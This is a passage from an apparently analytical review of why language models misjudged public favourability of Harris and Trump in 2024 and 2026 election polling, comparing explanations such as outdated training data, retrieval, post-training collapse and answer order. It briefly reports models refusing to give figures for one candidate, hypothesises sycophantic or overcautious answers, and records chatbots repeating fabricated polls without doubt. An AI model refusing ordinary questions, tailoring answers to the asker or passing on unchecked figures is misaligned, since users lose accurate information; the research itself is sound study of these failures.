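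A model learns from many years of text, and the last few months before the cutoff are only a small part of it. C is therefore better understood as the favourability at whatever time the model's estimate reflects. If the model blends several years, C is a weighted average of past ratings and can't be higher than the highest of them.

### Harris before and after July 2024

Harris's ratings rose quickly after Biden left the race on 21 July 2024 and endorsed her. Gallup measured a rise from 34% in June to 47% in August. Pew Research Center (2024) measured a smaller rise, from 36% in May to 44% in August, with an 18-point gain among Democrats and people who lean Democratic.

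Polling averages moved the same way. Harris's net favourability in 538's average rose from −17.4 points on 4 July to −0.9 later, according to Talking Points Memo's *Keep an Eye on Those Favorability Numbers*. If the share of people with no opinion had stayed the same, this 16.5-point gain would mean her favourable share rose by half as much, or about 8 points. But ABC News' *Favorable views of Kamala Harris have risen this summer* reported that the share of people who told AP-NORC they didn't know enough about her fell from 12% in June to 6% in August. With a 6-point drop, the same net gain implies that her favourable share rose by about 11 points.

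All the models in the 2024 favourability study came out before July 2024, so their original training text ended before Harris's favourability rose. The five benchmark polls all came after Biden withdrew. Outdated knowledge should therefore have made the models understate her favourability by roughly 8 to 14 points, depending on the pollster and the dates.

The table below uses Gallup's figures, with 34% from June as C and 48% from the poll of 16–28 September as N. The September poll is one of the five benchmarks, and Gallup (2024) published its full results.

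| Prediction for Harris | Error in late September (P − N) | Error against June opinion (P − C) | Change since June (C − N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34%, perfect but outdated | −14 | 0 | −14 |
| 42%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 23 September | −6 | +8 | −14 |
| 60%, median of the models | +12 | +26 | −14 |
| 80%, well below GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | +32 | +46 | −14 |

The outdated-knowledge view makes the errors for Harris harder to explain. If the models were describing the public of June 2024, their median prediction was about 26 points too high, not 12. The increase since June is 14 points using Gallup's 48% figure, and would still be 10 using the 44% Gallup measured only two weeks earlier.

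An earlier training cutoff wouldn't explain much of the error either. Washington Examiner's *Harris sees positive favorability ratings for first time in three years* (2024) reported that in 538's average, more people had viewed Harris unfavourably than favourably from July 2021 until September 2024. Only a model that mainly reflected the first half of 2021 would have learned that she was popular. Gallup's 53% was the highest rating it had recorded for her, so a model that accurately reflected public opinion at any earlier time would have been at most about 5 points too high in late September, and could not have predicted 60%, let alone 80%.

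Harris's ratings from early 2021 might explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the OpenAI models, was among the more accurate. AP-NORC's figure for Harris in August 2024 was about the same as when she took office, so a model that still reflected early 2021 could have been nearly right by luck. By the same reasoning, models trained on more recent text, from the years when Harris was unpopular, should have given lower figures, but GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave much higher ones.

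Trump's ratings changed less, and the direction depended on the source. Gallup's figure for him dropped 5 points to 41% in August. In the RealClearPolitics average, his net favourability rose from −12.3 on 13 July, the day of the attempt on his life, to −8.6 in August, according to RealClearPolling's *Harris' Favorability Rating Rises*. If the share of people without an opinion stayed the same, his favourable share rose by about 2 points. Outdated knowledge would therefore have caused only small errors for Trump, and their direction would have varied by pollster. Parikh and colleagues found a similar pattern for him, though differences between the benchmark polls would also produce one.

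### What outdated answers looked like in 2024

Some answers in the election dataset clearly came from old information. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* quotes a reply in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without web access, declined to predict vote shares by gender because Harris "is not currently the Democratic nominee". After 3 September, when she had been the nominee for about a month, a typical reply to the same question was that "it's not confirmed that Harris and Trump will be the nominees".

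On 14 August and many other dates, Gemini 1.0 Pro without web access produced a poll result in which 40% of voters thought an unnamed "Democratic candidate" would handle the economy best and 35% thought the Republican would. Another of its answers gave Biden's age as 80. He had turned 81 in November 2023, so the text behind that answer was probably at least eight months old when the study began.

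A reader can date these mistakes because they are about events. But if a model gives a politician's favourability as 42%, the number alone doesn't show whether it comes from an old poll, a current one or no poll.

Claude's prediction of 42% for Harris on 23 September is the closest to what outdated knowledge should produce. The next day, the model attributed a "slight increase" in her favourability to "campaign efforts". Raising an old rating in the thirties a little to allow for a campaign would give about 42%.

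The exit-poll prompt may have encouraged such an adjustment. It named Harris and specified that the answers would come from voters after the 2024 elections, so even an offline model could have inferred that she was a candidate. A model that had learned how parties rally round their nominees could then have raised its estimate, which might have reduced or even removed the expected understatement. However, to get from June's 34% to the median prediction of 60%, a model would have had to add 26 points, about twice the rise that Gallup measured.

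### Whether models follow changes in opinion

A model can give an outdated answer even when its training text includes newer surveys. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell past opinion from more recent opinion. They took 408 questions that two international survey programmes asked more than once between 1985 and 2022, on subjects such as religion, gender roles and trust. From these they made 10,360 pairs, each matching an earlier and a later year for the same question in the same country. In France, for example, 46.5% agreed in 2010 that people worried too much about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs, but only 17.4% agreed in 2020.

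Six models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, estimated what percentage of people chose each answer in each year. For each question and country, the prompts differed only in the year. To avoid mistaking a lack of knowledge for a poor sense of time, the researchers dropped the quarter of question-and-country combinations on which a model's undated estimate did not closely match any survey year.

When opinion had changed at least moderately, a model's predictions for the two years were usually close to each other. In 80% to 87% of these pairs, depending on the model, both predictions were closer to the survey from one year than to the survey from the other. Each prediction was closer to its own year's survey in only 9% to 15% of pairs. Models often predicted the direction of large changes correctly but underestimated their size. For questions about democracy, they predicted both years accurately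 in 71% of pairs where opinion had been stable and in 17% of pairs where it had changed strongly.

When the prompt gave no year, the models' estimates best matched the newest survey only 46% to 48% of the time. Adding the year improved 20% to 44% of predictions and worsened a similar share. Telling a model today's date is therefore unlikely to make its estimate reflect current opinion.

An earlier comparison, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), found that models matched recent waves of a values survey better than old ones. It suggests that this may be because the people who rate answers during post-training share current attitudes. Both results can be true. If a question has been asked in three years, a random choice would pick the newest only a third of the time, so 46% to 48% may still reflect some preference for recent opinion.

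The changes in *ChronoCulture* mostly happened over years or decades, while Harris's ratings rose within weeks. The models had also probably seen text from all the years covered, so their errors show that a model can blur together periods it has read about. That is a different problem from having no text from after the cutoff.

If missing recent text were the main problem, predictions should get worse for surveys after the training cutoff. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) tested this with repeated surveys of computer-security staff and found that the models matched the human answers poorly in every year, with no improvement before the cutoff and no steady decline after it. Training text may contain little about such specialised surveys, though, so the models may not have learned the earlier results either. National polls about a president or a presidential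 candidate get far more coverage.

### The 2026 Senate races

The 2026 midterm elections made it possible to test models on results that none of them could have been trained on. For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns simulated voters in 14 competitive Senate races and finalized their forecasts five weeks before election day. They used GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in September 2026. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) lists the model's stated training cutoff as April 2026, before most of the campaign.

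The researchers began with a table of estimates of how many people in the population had each of 21 million combinations of characteristics. They adjusted it to match the results of the 2024 election and Pew Research Center's 2026 figures for party identification. They then drew 1,000 descriptions of people for each state, and the model gave the probability that each person would vote for each candidate. The researchers judged the forecasts against polling averages from the same day.

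The errors below are errors in the margin between the two main parties, in percentage points. The scatter is the square root of the variance in the formula RMSE² = b² + variance, so for the simulated respondents it is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0.

| 14 Senate races, 2026 | Simulated respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average error towards Republicans | 5.7 | 3.8 |
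| Scatter around the average error | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Bias as a share of squared error | 47% | 35% |
| Correct winners | 9 | 10 |

The simulation was worse on both parts of the error, but mostly on bias. Its average squared error was about 28 higher than the polls', and its larger bias accounts for 18 of that. If an analyst had known both biases in advance and subtracted them, the RMSE would have been about 6.0 for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls.

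The direction of the bias fits the view that opinion had moved. Trump won in 2024, and two years later Democrats gained nine Senate seats and a 56–44 majority, according to *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026). A simulation that relied too much on the 2024 vote would have been too Republican. The model might have treated people's 2024 votes as too reliable a guide to 2026. The population table isn't necessarily to blame, because those votes don't change.

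The model could miss the margin by 5.7 points by failing to predict that a small share of voters would switch parties. Suppose that Trump won 52% of a state's two-party vote in 2024 and that the same people vote again. Each percentage point of the electorate that switches from Republican to Democrat changes the margin by two points, so a 5.7-point change requires 2.85% of voters to switch, or about one in every 18 people who had backed Trump.

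The largest errors were among young voters, independents who lean to neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. Verasight describes them as voters without a firm partisan anchor. The model had less information to predict the views of these groups, and some of them are also more likely to change their minds. The simulation got the direction of most differences between demographic groups right (its correlation with CNN Voter Poll estimates was 0.79), but it made the differences too small. Smith had found that other simulated samples exaggerated them.

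Outdated knowledge can't account for the whole 5.7 points, because the polls were based on fresh interviews and still leaned 3.8 points towards Republicans. The simulation was only 1.9 points more Republican than the polls on average, so a researcher who had compared it with polls alone would have missed two-thirds of its bias. This matters for favourability, where polls are the only benchmark.

Voters had five weeks to change their minds, so real movement could also explain part of the polls' error. But some pollsters' final surveys erred in the same direction. Stevenson compared the last polls from five organisations with the results of six Senate races that forecasters had rated toss-ups. The average miss ranged from 2.10 points for the New York Times/Siena poll to 7.15 for Emerson, and every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrat. In the last three presidential elections,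 polls had erred in the other direction.

Verasight scored the forecasts against preliminary returns from 5 November, two days after the election. Later counting may have changed the average errors, but it would have changed both equally, so the 1.9-point difference would remain. The RMSEs could change by different amounts. The figures are also rough because they cover only 14 races. If errors in different states were independent, the margin of error on the simulation's average bias would be about 3.6 points. The counts of correct winners, 9 and 10, differ by only one race.

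The test measured votes, not favourability. Its errors are in the margin, so an error of 5.7 points corresponds to less than 3 points on one candidate's share, which is small compared with the 13-point median error for Harris. Verasight also sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simulated ones are worse. It describes its method publicly and chose the benchmark's date to match the forecasts. But it also built the simulation that did worse, and a company that sells simulated respondents might have built a better one.

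### A simulated House vote with the opposite error

Another simulation of the 2026 midterms favored Democrats more than the polls did. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) simulated voters in the U.S. House elections during a single week of the campaign. Besides demographic traits, the researchers gave each simulated person a biography and memories of important events, and exposed some of them to news. The model answered questions about turnout and candidate choice in stages, following research on how people arrive at survey answers. The researchers combined the responses with population data to estimate the vote nationally and in each district.

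In the simulation, Democrats led by 18.7 points nationally, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. A version that used only demographic descriptions was less favourable to the Democrats. Adding more detail moved the estimate in the direction the polls suggested, but 10 points too far.

Jonaitis and colleagues randomly assigned some simulated people to judge from news and others to rely on what they remembered. The group with news gave Democrats a larger lead, although the uncertainty was substantial. The news seems to have pushed the estimate further past the polls, but it should have brought the estimate closer to them if outdated knowledge had been the main problem. The researchers caution that they can't fully separate the effects of the different parts of their method.

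The simulation would have been closer to the result than the polls were only if Democrats had won the national House vote by more than 13.7 points, halfway between the two figures. If the House polls had understated the Democratic lead by 3.8 points, as the Senate averages did, the true lead would have been 12.5 points, and the simulation would have overstated it by 6.2 points.

The two simulations of the same election missed the polls in opposite directions. They used different methods and studied different offices, so this difference doesn't identify the cause, but it makes it harder to attribute every error to a fixed left lean in the models or a fixed memory of the last election.

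### What retrieval changes

Retrieval gives a model newer information, but its answer then depends on what the search finds and how much weight the model gives it. A simple way to write this is

estimate = w × R + (1 − w) × M,

where R is the figure in the retrieved polls, M is the estimate the model would have given without them, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. If w is 1, the model repeats the polls. Its old error disappears, and the polls' error takes its place. In the 2026 Senate races, such a model would have been 3.8 points too Republican on average.

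In 2024, models still overstated Harris's favourability even with web search. They may have combined the polls they found with their own prior estimates. For example, a model that would have answered 80% without search, then found a poll with Harris at 48%, would answer 64% if it weighted the two equally. The search may also have failed to find a suitable poll, or the model may not have used it.

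Search results can also make answers less stable. In mid-September 2024, Gemini with web search answered that recent polls showed voters had more confidence in Harris than in Trump on the economy. Within a few days, it also answered that "most voters" preferred Harris on the economy and that voters were split, with some polls favouring each candidate. Cen and colleagues found the offline version more consistent, though it still referred only to a "Democratic candidate".

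An informal test from October 2026 shows how much current polls can change a forecast. For *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to predict who would win the House, the Senate and the governorships. When Wheeler told them to consult polls, betting markets and his own forecasting model, all ten predicted that Democrats would win both chambers. Without that material, six predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate.

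Democrats did win the Senate, so the added information helped. The six wrong forecasts are what one would expect if the models had missed the Democrats' gains during the campaign. But a question with two possible answers doesn't show how far the estimates moved, since a change of a point or two can reverse a close forecast. Wheeler also gave the chatbots several kinds of evidence at once, so the polls may not have made the difference. The ten matching answers weren't independent forecasts either, because, as Wheeler pointed out, the chatbots were reading the same few websites.

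Recent polls don't help much if they concern other subjects. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions from American polls conducted in October and November 2026, after the models' training. They rated each model by the size of the random sample that would have had the same average squared error. With no poll results in the prompt, Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a sample of 30 people. Adding 29 answers from other pollsters' surveys in the same week raised this to only 31, and adding answers from the previous week's edition of the same poll raised it to 33. Adding 29 answers from the edition that contained the question raised it to 54.

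If the models had mainly lacked recent news about public opinion, the other pollsters' recent results should have helped more. They did help more when none of the results in the prompt used the same answer options as the question being predicted. On those questions, they accounted for up to half of the best models' improvement.

A recent result for the same question is much more useful, and a model may just repeat it. When Bang and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 the previous result for a question, usually from about two weeks earlier, its prediction differed from that result by less than one point on average. Repeating the last result works well while opinion is stable, but in August 2024 a model that repeated Gallup's June figure for Harris would have been 13 points too low.

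Models can also repeat polls that nobody conducted. On 20 October 2026, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had invented most of its results. The New York Times and several poll-averaging websites had included its polls, which it had published since June. One of those websites, FiftyPlusOne, had become suspicious of a Mississippi Senate poll and requested the raw data. According to *Polling, Part I* (2026) on Electoral-vote.com, the shares of women and Black people in the sample matched the state's population exactly. FiftyPlusOne then paid to run the same questionnaire through the online survey service that Wedgewood said it had used, and got very different results.

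By then, chatbots had been quoting the invented figures for months. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) searched 151,872 answers about 63 competitive races, collected since 24 July from six AI services and ordinary Google Search. Wedgewood's numbers appeared in 869 answers, covering 15 races, on 83 of the 85 days with data. These included 298 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, 258 from ChatGPT, 147 from Claude, 13 from Gemini and 41 from ordinary Google Search.

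That is about 0.6% of all the answers, but many questions may not have required a poll. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 answers presented a Wedgewood poll as the latest survey. Innovating for the Public Good found no doubts about the pollster in the answers it reviewed for those races.

The figures came mainly from websites that collect polls, such as 270toWin, which 481 of the answers cited, and RealClearPolling, which 261 cited. FiftyPlusOne itself appeared in 97. None of the answers cited Wedgewood's own website. The chatbots often reported accurately what these sites had published, and people reading the sites saw the same numbers. Checking the answers against the sites' averages would not have exposed the problem, because the averages included the invented polls too.

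## The view that post-training and answer format create the error

A model may have learned roughly what the public thinks of a politician and still give a wrong figure. On this view, the error arises either because post-training changed how the model responds or because the form of the question favours some answers. Post-training could, for example, make the model sycophantic, so that its answer depends on who is asking. The other possible causes don't depend on the asker.

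If this view is right, the same model should predict public opinion more accurately when researchers ask in a different way, and its base version may be more accurate than the post-trained assistant. Researchers have made both comparisons, mostly with questions about issues rather than politicians.

### Answers that collapse onto one option

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public. They used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and recorded the probability each model gave each answer. If a model gave an answer a probability of 0.7, they treated the model like a population in which 70% of people choose that answer.

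For most survey questions, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a post-trained model from 2022, put more than 99% of the probability on a single answer. Measured by these probabilities, its approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99%. The researchers had asked the model the survey question itself, not what share of Americans approved of Biden, so this figure isn't an estimate of public opinion.

Santurkar and colleagues also scored how well each model's answers matched those of different groups, with 1 as a perfect match. The score for very conservative people fell from 0.772 with OpenAI's base model davinci to 0.661 with the post-trained text-davinci-003. For liberals it fell about half as much, from 0.774 to 0.721. The post-trained model's answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within those groups. AI21's post-trained model stayed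 close to its base models, so the effect probably depends on how the developer does post-training.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, studied the collapse in simpler tasks. They instructed GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 runs. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 78% of the time. When they ruled out 42, it gave 37 about half the time.

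To compare a model's answers with a target, they used the total variation distance,

D = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|,

where p_i is the model's share for answer i and q_i is the correct share. D is the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. For example, the 2024 exit poll found 47% favourable and 52% unfavourable for Harris, which leaves 1% without an opinion. If a model predicted 60%, 35% and 5%, D would be (13 + 17 + 4)/2, or 17 points. The error in any one share can never be larger than D.

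The distance grew at each stage of post-training in OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released a version from every stage. Averaged over five artificial targets, it was 24 points for the base model, 32 after training on example answers, 41 after training on preferences between answers, and 44 after a final stage that rewards answers a program verifies as correct. Further training does not always increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more words and symbols, but no instructions, had a distance of 17 points, compared with 20 for the base model and 54 for the post-trained one. All three base models that Jang and colleagues tested also failed on both targets with five unequal options.

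In these artificial tests, the prompt stated the correct percentages, so a model could simply repeat them. A test on 100 Pew questions gives better evidence that GPT-4o had usable knowledge of opinion. Jang and colleagues simulated 100 respondents for each question, and the totals differed from the real results by 46 points on average. When they asked for the percentages directly, in a single reply, the difference was 22 points. Matching the descriptions of the simulated respondents to the people who had answered each question did not improve the simulation. In a smaller test that repeated each combination of person and question 50 times, 57% of the combinations produced the same answer every time.

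GPT-4o was also one of the two models that put Harris above 80% in 2024, more than 33 points above the exit poll. Its distance on that question was therefore at least 1.5 times its average on the Pew questions, which had five options instead of three. This error was unusually large even for direct estimation, the method that avoids the collapse.

A one-sided answer could still affect a direct estimate if the model mixed it with what it had learned about the public. Suppose the model gives weight c to the answer it would pick itself, "favourable" for Harris (100%), and the remaining weight to the correct figure of 47%. An estimate of 80% requires 100c + 47(1 − c) = 80, so c is about 0.62. If the model would pick "unfavourable" for Trump (0%), the same weights would reduce his correct figure of 46% to 46 × 0.38, or about 17%. All the models' averages for him were much higher.

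### Base and post-trained models on the same questions

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3 32B. It used 59 questions about economic matters, each with four possible answers, from a September 2019 Pew survey. The models predicted the answers of the whole public and of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people.

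To simulate respondents, each model answered every question 100 times in its own words, without seeing the four options. The base models continued the text of an interview in which the participant had just said, for example, "I am a Democrat". The post-trained models were instructed to answer as that kind of person. Another language model then matched each reply to one of the options. Its choices agreed with a human annotator's on 74% of a sample of 200 replies. For direct estimation, the models gave a percentage for each option.

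The table shows the average total variation distance from Pew's results, in points.

| Model | Simulated respondents, base | Simulated respondents, post-trained | Direct estimation, base | Direct estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 26.3 | 45.8 | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 24.8 | 37.2 | 27.8 | 28.5 |
| OLMo 3, 32B | 27.4 | 42.7 | 22.3 | 18.5 |

As simulated respondents, the base models did better than the post-trained ones in all 21 combinations of model pair and population, but they were still not very accurate. Dividing the answers equally among the four options would have given an average distance of 27.1 points, and the base models beat that in only 11 of the 21 cases. Their errors tended to be between nearby options, though, and by the earth mover's distance, which counts such errors as smaller, they beat the equal split in 20 cases.

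The post-trained models' replies were too similar to one another. The overlap in two-word phrases between replies was 8 to 14 times as large as for the base models, even though the researchers had raised the temperature to encourage variety. They suggest that post-training gives a model a single character, the helpful assistant, which then plays the Democrat or the Protestant. A simpler possibility is that post-training makes all output less varied, and their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

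In direct estimation, post-training improved the two larger models but made the smallest, the 7B model, slightly worse because its predictions for some groups got worse. Its distance for the public as a whole fell from 23.5 to 17.5 points, but its distance for very conservative people rose from 26.8 to 37.0. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on direct estimation, did best, with an average distance of 14.2 points.

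Parikh and colleagues analysed post-trained models' direct estimates for voters as a whole. On the same kind of estimate, none of Grief-Albert and colleagues' three pairs of models did worse after post-training. The failures of simulated respondents are therefore weak evidence about the 2024 figures. If post-training caused the error for Harris, it must have acted through something that questions about the economy don't bring out, or something peculiar to the commercial models.

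The results also show what size of error is normal. For the public as a whole, Claude Opus 4.6 was 13 points from Pew's results, and the post-trained open models were 17 to 19 points away. A typical model's 13-point error for Harris is not remarkable by comparison, although these distances cover four answer options and the Harris error concerns one share. It is more surprising that nine configurations all missed in the same direction. Grief-Albert and colleagues' distances are unsigned, so they can't show whether their models did the same.

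The comparison has other limits. The survey dates from 2019, while the models' training text ran to 2024 or 2025, so some apparent errors may be changes in opinion. Companies don't release the base versions of their leading models, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for those. The researchers also averaged several estimates from each base model but took only one from each post-trained model. By the distance measure they used, an averaged estimate can't be further from the survey result than the separate estimates are on average, and it is usually closer. Post-trained models' advantage in direct estimation may therefore be larger than the table shows.

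### Exaggerated differences between groups

Post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between the six groups. When simulating respondents, they produced gaps about twice as large as those in Pew's data, while the base models' gaps were about 70% of the real size. The base models were better at predicting which groups differed most, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 after post-training.

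A larger experiment found the same exaggeration in newer commercial models. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) described 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, one at a time, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, and had the models answer 15 attitude questions as each person. The descriptions accounted for 19% of the variation in the real participants' answers, and produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated ones. Rerunning a prompt added only about 12% of the variation that real people show beyond what their descriptions predict. Suchecki and Florès didn't test base models, so their results don't show whether post-training was responsible.

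When a model exaggerates the gaps between groups, the errors can cancel out in the national figure, but not if a group's estimate hits 0% or 100%. Suppose Democrats are 40% of the public, and 90% of them like a politician, compared with 20% of everyone else. The national figure is 48%. Doubling each group's distance from 48% would put Democrats at 132% and everyone else at −8%. Capping those estimates at 100% and 0% lowers the national figure to 40%.

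In this example, the exaggeration makes the politician look less popular, which is the opposite of the error for Harris. The 2024 prompt also asked for one figure for all voters, so exaggerated group figures could have affected the answer only if the models had calculated it from figures for Democrats, Republicans and independents. Their short replies give little sign that they did.

### The order and labels of the answers

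When a model chooses from a list, it may favour the first answer, or the one labelled A, whatever the question. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) separated these two preferences by shuffling the positions and letters independently. Models showed both on most questions, and the letter preference was usually stronger. The position preference was much weaker in larger models, but the letter preference was common at every size.

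The main experiment in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* put questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models. After the researchers shuffled the answers to cancel out the models' preferences for certain answer positions or letters, the responses moved towards an equal split among the options, regardless of a model's size or training data. This makes it hard to tell which group a model resembles, because a model that answers at random will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided.

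Varying the prompt can also make simulated respondents more accurate. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the answers, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal description across simulated respondents, GPT-4o's average distance from Pew's results fell from 46 to 36 points. Varying only the spacing, punctuation and opening words produced almost none of this improvement. A simulated respondent that repeats one answer under a fixed prompt may therefore give a different one when the options are reordered.

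The evidence on wording is mixed. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) report that 18 models' predictions of Americans' policy opinions were severely sensitive to the prompt. Gong and colleagues had earlier found that small changes in wording made little difference when GPT-4o mini estimated percentages directly.

The 2024 prompt listed the answers for both candidates as "Favorable, Unfavorable, Omit", without letters, so only a preference for position could have mattered. If being first added 13 points to "Favorable", the models should have put Trump at about 59%, since his favorable rating in the exit poll was 46%. Their estimates for him showed no such increase. Some models prefer the last answer, but that would have added to "Omit" instead.

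An order effect could still have been one of two causes of the error. Suppose the order adds k points to any politician's favourable share, while a separate error adds d points for Democrats and subtracts d points for Republicans. Harris's signed error is then k + d, and Trump's is k − d. If Trump's error is about zero, k and d must be about equal. Each would have to be about 6.5 points to produce the median error for Harris, and more than 16.5 points to produce GPT-4o's.

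This combination would explain how the models' estimates could rise so far for Harris without falling for Trump, which skewed text can't easily explain. But the models' averages varied much more for Harris than for Trump, so k and d would have had to grow together from model to model and nearly cancel for Trump every time. Research on answer order gives no reason to expect that coincidence. Most of that research also concerns models that pick one answer, which is a different task from writing three percentages that add up to 100.

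### Caution and safe numbers

Parikh and colleagues suggest that safety training may have moved the models towards predictions that seemed less risky or more socially acceptable. Moving towards 50%, which takes no side, could raise Harris's figure from the correct 47% to 50% at most. Moving to an equal split among the three listed answers, which is also neutral, would lower it to 33%. For caution to move a correct prediction up to 60%, the safe figure must be at least 60%, and the caution can't have applied as strongly to Trump.

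Politeness might also lead a model to avoid reporting that many people dislike someone. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that models described themselves in more socially desirable terms when they had enough questions to recognise a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify such a test from five questions with over 90% accuracy. The bias was larger in bigger and newer models. However, those answers concerned the models' own personalities, and a habit of speaking well of everybody would also have raised Trump's figure.

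Caution could explain the 2024 pattern only if models were more cautious about one candidate than the other. That is possible, since Claude 3 Haiku refused to give figures for Harris but not for Trump. For instance, a model trained to avoid disparaging women or ethnic minorities might avoid giving a low figure for Harris but not for Trump. No published experiment has tested this.

Refusal rates are a rough test of whether caution caused the error. Cen and colleagues found that GPT models refused the questions about candidates and adjectives most often and Gemini models least often, with Claude models in between. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had the largest errors for Harris, and Gemini 1.0 Pro with web search had one of the smallest, which is consistent with caution as the cause. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was as close to the polls as Gemini, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 42% on 23 September was below the polls.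 Refusing to answer is also different from giving a cautious number, since OpenAI could have trained its models to decline some questions without changing the figures they give when they answer.

### Errors that change with the question

Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, argue that the direction of the error is unpredictable. The mechanisms described so far would instead distort many questions in a predictable way. The researchers had models answer survey questionnaires and compared their answers with those of real respondents. On each topic, the models' answers were strongly biased and varied little, but the direction of the bias changed at random from one topic to the next. Boelaert and colleagues call this machine bias.

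In an earlier version of the paper, they contrasted this idea with two others: that models can represent the public, and that models favour the views of particular social groups. *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), a set of reading notes, quotes their proposed standard for social bias. A researcher must show that the model "consistently favors the position of a person or of a group", not just that its answers are far from the truth. By that standard, the models did not show a social bias. The low variation in their answers accounted for most of the pattern of errors, and describing a different kind of person changed the answers only slightly.

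That last finding conflicts with those of Grief-Albert and colleagues and of Suchecki and Florès, whose models reacted too strongly to descriptions. The experiments used different models and questions, and the newer models may follow descriptions more closely. All the studies found that people who share a description disagree with one another more than simulated respondents do. Suchecki and Florès also cite Bisbee and colleagues (2024), who found that simulated answers had too little variation and changed with the wording of the prompt and the date. A bias measured one month may therefore differ the next, as the change in GPT-4o's answers in October 2024 also suggests.

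Other results support the idea that a model's leaning depends on the topic. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, although liberal overall, was closest to conservatives on subjects such as religion. They also measured how often the group a model most resembled on one topic was the group it most resembled overall. The score for text-davinci-003 was 0.575, where 1 would mean the same group on every topic. Cen and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o's exit-poll answers implied a Harris win or a Trump win, depending on the question.

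Errors on American partisan questions seem to lean toward Democrats' views. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, six models gave answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions when the prompt didn't describe who was asking. If the errors' direction were random, the figure would be about 50%. A model could lean modestly across political questions and also make a large error specific to each one.

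If errors vary between politicians for reasons unrelated to party, a comparison of two politicians is very weak evidence of a model's partisan lean. Suppose each politician's error is an independent draw from the same distribution. The model will look left-leaning half the time, when Harris's error is higher than Trump's, and right-leaning the other half, even though it has no partisan bias.

The agreement among models is harder to explain by chance. If nine configurations each had an independent, even chance of overstating Harris, all nine would do so one time in 512. They were not independent, since two of them were other configurations with web search added, and models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. But Boelaert and colleagues' argument concerns how errors vary between topics, so it does not by itself explain why so many models made the same error on the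 same question.

The two kinds of error can be written together. Let L be a lean that raises Democrats and lowers Republicans by the same amount, and let m_H and m_T be the errors peculiar to the questions about Harris and Trump. The signed errors are L + m_H for Harris and −L + m_T for Trump, and the difference between them is

2L + m_H − m_T.

Suppose that the question-specific errors are independent and follow a bell curve around zero, with a typical size of 12 points. The typical size of m_H − m_T is then 12√2, or about 17 points. If the median model's error was 13 points for Harris and about zero for Trump, chance could easily produce that 13-point difference without any lean. The same difference would be equally unremarkable with a lean of 10 points, which predicts a difference of 20. For GPT-4o the difference was probably more than 30 points. With no lean, fewer than one in ten models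 would show a gap that large in either direction, though it is less surprising here because GPT-4o was one of the two most extreme of nine models.

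## Tests that can tell the explanations apart

The table shows what should happen to a model's favourability estimates under each explanation when a researcher changes one thing and keeps the rest the same.

| Change | Skewed training text | Answers fitted to the asker | Opinion moved after the cutoff | Post-training and answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the asker's party | No effect | Estimates rise for politicians from the asker's party | No effect | No effect |
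| Use the base model | Error remains | Error mostly disappears | Error remains | Error disappears if post-training caused it |
| Use a later training cutoff | Error remains unless the mix of text has changed | No effect | Error shrinks | No effect |
| Supply current polls | Error shrinks if the model relies on them | A gap between askers may remain | Error disappears if the model relies on them | A preference for one answer position may remain |
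| Reverse the answer order | No effect | No effect | No effect | Estimates change if order caused the error |
| Compare politicians by party and fame | Error follows party, perhaps more strongly for little-known politicians | Error follows the party the model expects the asker to support | Error follows each politician's change in ratings | Answer order affects everyone alike, but caution may not |

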